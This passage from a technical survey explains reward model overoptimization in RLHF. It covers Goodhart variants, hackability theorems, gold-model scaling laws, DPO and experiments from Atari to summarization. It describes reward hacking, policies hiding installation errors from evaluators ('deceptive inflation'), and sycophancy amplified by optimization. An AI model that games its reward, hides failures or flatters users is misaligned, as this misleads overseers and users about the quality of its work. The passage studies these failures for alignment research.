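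In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The length example is one case. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the same error more generally, as a simple formula that fits well only because the more complicated terms are small in the observed range. They also describe cases where the relationship itself changes, such as a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. The extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimization increases.

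Causal Goodhart can occur without any unusual outputs. Suppose that informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Length then predicts quality without causing it. Someone who picks the longest of several ordinary answers may still get an informative one. But a policy that learns to produce length directly can pad its answers, which raises the score without improving them, even if they stay within the range of lengths that labelers saw. Gao and colleagues also use this example, though they apply "causal Goodhart" more loosely, to selection as well as to deliberate changes.

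In the adversarial variant, a second agent uses its knowledge of how the measure works to pursue its own goals. For example, a policy that had learned what its reward model responds to might add a false statement that an expert had checked the answer. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this in their 2022 experiments because they considered the models too weak for such strategies. They warned that the trends they had measured might not hold for more capable models.

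Several of these mechanisms can operate in one training run, and they need different remedies. Shrinking the scores can correct for noise, but it would leave the padding and the 800-word answers at the top of the ranking.

### How a rare bad output can win

The score can overstate quality even for outputs within the starting policy's range. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where true quality is the probability that an output is acceptable. The score gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward.

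| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before optimization, this reward model looks very good. Its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with quality, and it correctly ranks 92% of random pairs of different outputs. It makes mistakes only on pairs that include C, which are rare. The average true quality is 0.743.

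Best-of-n returns C whenever C appears among the draws, because C has the highest score. With four draws, that happens only 8% of the time. Selection mostly replaces B with A, and average quality rises to 0.84. But C becomes more likely to appear with every extra draw. From 19 draws onwards, average quality is lower than without selection. At 100 draws, best-of-n returns C 87% of the time and average quality is 0.47.

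Lowering the penalty coefficient λ in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar effect. When λ is 0.05, the best policy produces C about 5% of the time, and average quality is 0.86. When λ is 0.005, it produces C 69% of the time, and average quality is 0.55. As λ approaches zero, the probability of C approaches 100% and average quality falls toward 0.4.

C beats A by only 0.02 points. A developer checking the reward model on random outputs would see C once in 50 and might reasonably consider the error negligible. Strong optimization selects the outputs ranked at the very top, so the size and frequency of errors on ordinary outputs are poor guides to its result.

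### When a proxy is unhackable

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designers did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule it out completely. They call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

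where J is a policy's expected reward. Moving from π to π′ would then look like progress but make things worse. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who cares about all three equally. Rewarding the robot for the attic and the bedroom is safe in this sense, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because the robot never earns more by cleaning fewer rooms. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more than cleaning both of the other rooms.

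Unhackable proxies exist here because the robot has only eight possible plans. But a language model assigns probabilities to outputs, and training can adjust those probabilities by any amount. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include all such adjustments, even if only those within a small region, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy and so gives no guidance.

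Expected reward is a sum of probabilities weighted by reward, so each reward function has one direction of steepest increase in the space of policies. Unless two reward functions share that direction, some small change in the probabilities raises one expected reward and lowers the other.

A proxy can rank every output correctly and still score the worse of two policies higher. Suppose that three outputs have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1.9 and 2. A policy that produces the best output 60% of the time and the worst 40% has an expected reward of 1.2 on both measures. A policy that always produces the middle output gets 1.9 from the proxy but a true reward of only 1. To be unhackable, a proxy must also get the relative sizes of the differences right. In the language model setting, it has to equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus an offset that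 depends only on the prompt. A reward model fitted to a finite set of human choices is unlikely to meet this standard. The paper also shows that considering only policies that already score close to the maximum does not relax it.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the first claim, but the second goes beyond it. As they acknowledge, hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. In the three-output case just described, an optimizer that continued to the end would settle on the best output. The definition of hackability also includes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. For example, a proxy for washing dishes might give no credit for solving climate change, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find a way to do that. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee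 that a higher score never means a worse policy. Skalse and colleagues advise checking a trained policy independently before deploying it.

### Other possible curves

Optimizing against a flawed reward model does not always lower true quality, and it never does if the error is the same for every output. Gans proves that if the score equals true quality, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty never lowers average quality, however small the penalty. Strong optimization is harmful only when there are errors it can exploit.

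Even then, true quality can change in several ways. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that Khalaf and colleagues (2025) identified four patterns for methods that select among outputs: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The noise model produces steady improvement, and Gans's example produces improvement followed by decline.

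Average true reward declines immediately when the reward model overrates something the policy already does often. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five outputs. The starting policy produces a worthless output half the time, and the proxy scores that output highest. Average true reward starts at 0.31, drops to 0.18 with best-of-2, and approaches zero as the number of draws grows. With the same starting policy but a different proxy, whose errors fall on two rare outputs, average true reward rises to 0.68 at best-of-8 before it declines.

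In an example of the fourth path, a policy gives a mediocre answer (true quality 0.5) 90% of the time, a useless one (0) 9% of the time and an excellent one (1) 1% of the time. The reward model correctly ranks the excellent answer first but ranks the useless one above the mediocre one. The average quality of a single draw is 0.46. Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 draws lowers the average to 0.24, because useless answers displace mediocre ones and excellent answers are still rare. With 100 draws the average is 0.63, and it approaches 1 as the number of draws increases.

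The distance a policy has moved from its starting point does not show which path it is on. Another example in the same paper has three equally likely outputs, one of which the proxy overrates. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting policy produces the overrated output less often than the starting policy did, while one with a divergence of only 0.013 produces it more often. A developer who stopped at the first sign of falling quality would be right in Gans's example but wrong in the case of the rare excellent answer. The score rises in both cases, so it does not help the developer tell them apart.

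## Experiments comparing the reward model's score with true reward

To find out which of these curves a real reward model produces, researchers have to measure true reward separately while they optimize the reward model's score. They have measured it with video game scores, human labelers, answer keys and larger reward models. In most of the experiments, true reward rose at first and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing.

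### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the game score. Each agent first imitated an expert's recorded games. A reward model then learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and the agent trained for 50 million steps to maximize the predicted reward. Only 500 of the 6,800 comparisons in the full schedule came at the start, so the reward model kept learning from the agent's latest play.

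In most runs, a synthetic oracle like the one in Christiano et al. (2017) provided the comparisons, so the team could check the learned reward against the game's own reward.

The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, although training should have been easier with a reward model that had already finished learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score fell sharply, because they had found loopholes in the reward model.

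An ordinary check of the reward model would have missed this reward hacking. When Ibarz and colleagues compared learned and real reward on the play of successfully trained agents, the two matched reasonably well in both Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. But the new agents played in ways those agents had not. The team found lasting reward hacking only when they stopped giving the reward model new feedback. When feedback continued, new comparisons could correct an exploit once the agent used it often, though the score sometimes dropped for a while first.

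### Human preferences for summaries

Text has no equivalent of a game score to measure true reward, so Stiennon and colleagues used human judgments. They trained several policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, changing the penalty coefficient λ to vary how strongly each policy optimized the score. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers preferred the policy's summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

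The reward model had little basis for judging the heavily optimized summaries. According to the team's published counts, it was trained on about 47,000 comparisons, fewer than 6% of which included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning. That policy had a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from its starting point, while the over-optimized policy whose summaries the team printed was at about 250 nats.

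Those summaries are strange and formulaic. A post about a broken fridge produced "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" All eight printed examples contain three question marks followed by the words "negatively effecting", and most end by asking for help. They still convey the rough gist of each post, which may partly explain why the reward model scored them highly.

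Moderate optimization worked well in the same project. The final policies, a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a 6.7-billion-parameter one, were trained against newer reward models and had divergences of 18 and 14 nats, respectively. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries.

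The larger reward model was also about as good as a second labeler at predicting labels on the outputs of the policy trained against it. It agreed with labelers on 62% of pairs written by that policy, down from 70% for pairs written by the model before reinforcement learning. But the labelers' agreement with each other fell by a similar amount, from 71% to about 60%, because the pairs had become harder to judge. In this project, then, reward models still predicted labels on optimized outputs at 14 nats, but failed badly at some point before 250.

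### Scaling laws from a gold reward model

Tracing the whole curve precisely would take far more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the labelers with the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which served as a "gold" model whose scores they treated as the true reward.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions. The team used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score throughout. They set the starting policy's average score to 0 and scaled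 the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

The gold score followed simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. Then the average gold score R is approximately

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n

R = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. A larger a means faster early gains, and a larger b means an earlier decline.

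For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so true reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, true reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. The formula for reinforcement learning has weaker support, because they chose it after seeing the full curves. It also can't be right very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

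To illustrate the best-of-n formula with invented numbers, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives the following values.

| Outputs drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 |

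True reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws. Most of the gain comes from the first ten draws, and going from 1,400 to 60,000 loses only about 7% of the gain. The gain disappears entirely at d = 5, but getting there would take about 200 billion draws per prompt. In this example, best-of-n would waste a lot of computation long before it did serious harm. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy, so it can more easily reach the steep part of its curve.

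A developer training on human preferences can't use the formulas to find the peak from the proxy score, because estimating a and b requires gold scores, which the developer doesn't have. The team also tried to find a formula for the proxy score but could not get a satisfactory fit.

### What changes the curve

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while holding the policy and the data fixed. For best-of-n, the coefficients a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy, and b shrank as the proxies grew. Larger proxies therefore led to a higher peak in true reward, but true reward still declined after the peak.

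More data also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. At 2,000 comparisons the average test loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The team could not describe the effect of data on a and b as neatly as the effect of size.

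The size of the policy made little difference to how it exploited the reward model. A policy with six billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started with better answers. The comparison covers only two sizes of policy, both small and weak by current standards, so a much stronger policy could still plausibly exploit a reward model faster.

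Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n both to reach its peak and to decline from it. Best-of-60,000 has a divergence of only 10 nats, less than either of the successful summarization policies. A divergence that is safe for one method can therefore be too large for the other. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that people judged summaries from the two methods to be about equally good when their average reward was the same.

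### Training without a separate reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons and never fit a separate reward model. They use the known solution for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give

r(x, y) = λ · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt

Every policy has an implicit reward, which is high for outputs that have become more likely than they were before training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy to make this implicit reward better predict the labelers' choices. There is no separate score for the policy to exploit, so one might expect overoptimization to disappear.

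In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each model size and method, they tried seven values of λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, GPT-4 preferred their summaries more often at first, then less often. With weak penalties, the best results often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model's results declined almost immediately, while those of the largest model trained with IPO declined little or not at all.

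The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well when GPT-4's preferences replaced the gold score. But a curve with the same shape as the best-of-n formula fitted about equally well, so the experiments are stronger evidence for a rise and fall than for any particular equation.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the comparisons constrain the trained policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and labelers see only the first two. One labeler prefers the first, another prefers the second, and the starting policy gives the two equal probability. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever the trained policy also gives those two equal probability, whether it produces each half the time or produces each 1% of the time and the third response 98% of the time. Real preference data covers a tiny share of possible responses, which leaves a lot of room for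 this kind of error.

Among policies of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had no visible relationship to how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' summaries. Accuracy was therefore no better a guide for implicit rewards than it is for separate reward models.

### A hand-written proxy for legal reasoning

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) used a hand-written formula as the proxy instead of a learned reward model. The formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and gave nothing for a correct answer. The researchers used it to train the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks. The smoothed proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, no better than chance, to 7.2%.

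Most of this collapse came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens. The formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they reached it, leaving little or no room for the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or was running out of tokens. They also used only one random seed.

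The study measures true reward reliably because the questions have known answers. It is good evidence that a model can earn more and more of a badly chosen reward while becoming useless. But it provides little evidence about reward models trained on human preferences, because people comparing two legal answers would probably notice that one never reached a conclusion.

### How much true reward a set of comparisons can support

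Gao and colleagues had left open how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed an answer that September. If a developer has M comparisons and allows the policy a KL divergence of at most K, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit, so more optimization helps only while K is below log M, and more data helps only when K is above it.

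The derivation treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log n), and choosing it produces a divergence of about log n. A divergence of K therefore allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). The amount of data also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those 2M, for a gain of at most about σ√(2 log 2M).

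Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can come close to this limit. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses and so rank the whole set. The logarithm of √(2M) is half the logarithm of 2M, so the gain from picking the top response is smaller than the limit only by a factor of about √2. The gain grows at the same rate when the labels contain random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

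The ceiling grows with the square root of log M, so adding comparisons raises it slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M from 9.2 to 18.4, which raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 1.4, from roughly 4.3 standard deviations of true reward to 6.1. To benefit, a developer would also have to double the divergence. With best-of-n, this requires increasing the number of draws per prompt from about 27,000 to about 270 million.

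To test the formula, the team used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. For each amount of data, from 600 comparisons upwards, the team measured the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts for any n up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted slightly better than √log M. With noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, and weaker evidence for the exact rate. The factor of 1.4 comes from the theory. The fitted curves include an extra constant,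 and none extends beyond 300,000 comparisons.

The formula also gives an upper limit on true reward but does not describe how true reward might fall. The proof that this limit can nearly be reached uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Optimizing such a proxy never lowers true reward on average. An ordinary reward model has no such guarantee, so a developer who exceeds the useful divergence may lose true reward rather than just stop gaining it. Aouad and colleagues also did not train any policies. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed one, which leaves out the gradual drift towards new outputs that reinforcement learning can cause.

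### What a gold reward model can and cannot show

The gold models in the 2022 and September 2026 experiments are themselves learned reward models, and their scores count as the true reward only because the researchers defined them that way.

This method is a valid test of whether a reward model's scores keep matching those of the source of its labels as optimization continues. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, that source was perfectly consistent and supplied as many as 90,000 training labels, yet the proxies' scores still diverged from its scores. Careless or inconsistent labelers therefore can't fully explain overoptimization. The method also allows fair comparisons between proxies, because the same source scores all of them, and it lets researchers score millions of outputs, which would be too expensive to have people read.

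This kind of experiment can't show that people would agree with the gold model's score. Gao and colleagues give an example in which their gold model appears to be wrong. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy reward model had 12 million parameters.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
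| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer to the riddle is a sponge. The gold model correctly scored the tornado much lower, but it gave the pothole the highest score, so replacing the correct answer with the pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment. We can't tell from one riddle how often this happens, but averaging over many prompts would not remove an error that the gold model makes consistently.

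Errors that the proxy and gold models share are a particular concern. Both models came from the GPT-3 family in the 2022 experiments, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from applying to real settings. If both models overrated long, confident answers, optimization would raise both scores even as people judged the answers to be getting worse. The gold model may also be unreliable on heavily optimized outputs, which are probably as unfamiliar to it as they are to the proxy. The low scores it gives them could be too low or still too high, and only human judgments could show which.

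The general shape of the curve, a rise followed by a fall, is more trustworthy than the specific numbers. Stiennon and colleagues found the same shape with human labelers, and Ibarz and colleagues found that learned reward stopped tracking game score in experiments that used no gold reward model. But a developer can't assume that human approval will peak at the same divergence as a gold score.

Gao and colleagues identify another gap, between the labels and what people want, that their setup leaves out completely. A human labeler can choose a response that only appears to match their intentions, but a gold model has no intentions for its labels to misrepresent.

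## Errors in the human judgments that reward models copy

If a reward model predicted labelers' choices perfectly, even on heavily optimized outputs, its score would still only measure their approval. People often approve of good work, but they also approve of bad work when they share its mistakes, have too little time to check it, or can't see what the AI system did. Training a policy to maximize approval doesn't favor good work over bad work that people approve of equally.

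### When evaluators see only part of what happened

OpenAI researchers encountered an early case in 2017, when they used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Because the evaluators judged what the camera showed them, more comparisons from the same camera would have trained a reward model to reproduce their mistake more precisely.

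Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns in such cases. They point out that AI assistants increasingly do their work in the background, browsing websites or running software that users never look at. In their model, an evaluator sees an observation o(s) of the events s, forms a belief B about what might have happened, and compares outputs by their expected value under that belief. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns

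G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

where G is the true value and the sum runs over every course of events s′ that the evaluator considers possible. Two courses of events that look the same to the evaluator always get the same score.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. The assistant can run the installation with a setting that hides error messages. The values below are invented for illustration.

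| What happens | True value | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeds | 2 | A success message |
| Assistant never tries | 0 | Nothing |
| Installation fails, error visible | −1 | An error message |
| Installation fails, error hidden | −2 | Nothing |

If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors has an average true value of 0.5, and one that hides them has an average of 0. But if an evaluator who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the assistant never tried, the evaluator values the log at 0.25 × (−2) = −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a visible error. The evaluator therefore rates the assistant that hides errors at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.75, and training favours it over the honest one. Training favours the honest assistant only if the evaluator thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above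 50%.

Lang and colleagues use the term deceptive inflation for cases where a trained policy looks better than the best policy and makes the evaluator overestimate its work by more. The definition does not require any intention to deceive. They also define overjustification, in which a policy gives up true value to stop the evaluator from underestimating its work. For example, a very suspicious evaluator may assume that a silent installation never happened, so the assistant learns to print long logs that nobody wants to read. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

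Their main theorem is that if RLHF produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy isn't the one that looks best, then the RLHF policy must show at least one of these two faults. A policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent value than the truly optimal policy but a lower true value, so the evaluator must overestimate it by more, or underestimate it by less, than it does the truly optimal policy. The result also applies to DPO, because the problem is in the human comparisons.

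If developers knew exactly what evaluators could see and what they believed, they could account for this when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed. It produced the optimal policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had switched off error messages, so no set of comparisons could show how much the evaluator would mind the difference. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated evaluator's.

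### Sycophancy in preference data

People can also prefer the worse answer even when they can see everything relevant. The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. It became widely known after OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined preference data to look for the source of sycophancy. Its results describe models from 2023, but they remain the standard evidence that labelers reward sycophancy.

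"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (Sharma et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of responses from a public set of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model fitted to these features correctly predicted the labelers' choices on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed the probability of a response being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful responses when other features were equal.

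Sharma and colleagues also tested whether labelers and reward models prefer truthful responses to persuasive false ones. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions and asks for a comment. For each misconception, they had a language model write 4,096 responses that agreed with the user, and used a reward model to pick the most convincing. They compared it with two truthful responses, a bare correction and a correction with an explanation.

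The reward model behind Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, scored the sycophantic response above the bare correction 95% of the time. This figure exaggerates the problem, because the bare correction gave no details and the sycophantic response was the best of thousands. A correction that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the misconceptions that were hardest to recognize as false, the sycophantic response still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who chose between these two responses without internet access also tended to prefer the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. Collecting more labels from the same kind of worker would therefore not fully correct the reward model.

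Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When researchers used it to choose among up to 32 responses from an earlier model, the chosen responses were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often, and more often gave kinder feedback on writing the user liked. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed too.

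A sycophantic reward model can therefore still reduce sycophancy if the starting policy is sycophantic enough, but by less than a better judge would. In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic and selected the best of 4,096 responses to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the responses selected by the Claude 2 reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of those selected by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

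### When optimization amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when optimization makes an unwanted behaviour more common. They start from the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which weights each output y by exp(b·r(y)), where b = 1/λ is the strength of optimization. Let g(y) be 1 if an output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The share of outputs that show the behaviour after optimization is

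E_b[g] = E₀[g · e^(br)] / E₀[e^(br)]

where E₀ is an average over the starting policy. Subtracting the original share, E₀[g], gives

E_b[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, e^(br)) / E₀[e^(br)]

The denominator is always positive, so the behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the starting policy. This means it must be overrepresented among the starting policy's high-scoring outputs. A similar result holds for best-of-n, with a power of the output's rank in place of the exponential.

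For example, suppose that 20% of a policy's answers to some prompt are sycophantic and score 1 point higher than the honest ones. At b = 1, the odds of a sycophantic answer relative to an honest one are multiplied by e, or about 2.72. The sycophantic share rises to 0.2 × 2.72 / (0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8), or about 40%.

| Strength of optimization (b) | Penalty coefficient (λ) | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
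| 0 | no optimization | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 97% |

When the sycophantic answer has a 1-point lead, labelers still choose the honest answer 27% of the time, but at b = 5 the policy gives it only 3% of the time. This happens even though the reward model predicts the labelers' choices exactly. Best-of-n has the same effect. A sycophantic answer wins whenever one is drawn, so sycophantic answers make up 59% of the results with four draws and 89% with ten.

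The share of sycophantic answers also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of that policy's answers were sycophantic, the share at b = 2 would be 7% instead of 65%. Shapira and colleagues note that optimization has little sycophancy to amplify if the starting policy is already confident of the right answer, whatever the user believes.

Weak optimization increases sycophancy if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Strong optimization can reverse the trend, as in the earlier case of the rare excellent answer. Suppose that all the sycophantic answers in the example score 1, while 99% of the honest ones score 0 and 1% are outstanding and score 3. The sycophantic share rises from 20% to 36% at b = 1, then falls to 6% at b = 3, because the outstanding answers then make up most of the total.

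### How labelers create the difference in scores

Optimization amplifies an existing difference in scores, which Shapira and colleagues trace to labelers' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of the labelers' choice, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of labelers who prefer the agreeing answer. If the formula describes labelers correctly and the reward model fits their choices perfectly, the average score difference between agreeing and correcting answers is the average of these log-odds. If the fit is imperfect, labeler bias still produces a difference in the same direction as long as the bias is large compared with the error.

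This measure of bias can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of all comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so agreeing answers score slightly lower on average than corrections.

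Labelers may reward agreement because it seems supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Based on the second explanation, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as happens when companies train models on their users' ratings. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of an issue would not remove the bias, because labelers can still reward agreement with users on both sides.

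To see how common the problem is, the researchers scored answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In each prompt, the user asked a factual question and either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's first reply. For each prompt, the researchers had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the proportion was similar for all three reward models.

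They then used best-of-n sampling with a separate policy. As they drew more answers per prompt, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The average score difference had therefore predicted the direction of change for answers from a model that had not been used to measure it. The policy was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

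These experiments support the mechanism better than they support the 30% to 40% figure. The researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing and correcting answers, and they acknowledge that a reward model might have scored the agreeing ones higher for their encouraging tone rather than their agreement. One of the prompts they print asks for the assistant's favourite colour, so it contains no false belief to correct. The reward models are also smaller and older than those leading developers use. On most prompts, the correcting answers received the higher reward, which fits the mixed results for Claude 2.

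Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level:

penalty = max{0, (1/b) · log(m₁ / m₀)}

where m₁ is the average of e^(br) over the starting policy's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. In the example with a 1-point lead, m₁ is e^b and m₀ is 1, so the penalty is exactly 1 point and the sycophantic share stays at 20%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting one, the result is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, as measured by KL divergence. The team proved this but did not train a model with it. In practice the penalty needs a detector that recognizes agreement with a false belief, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors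 just as it exploits the reward model's.

### Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead evaluators

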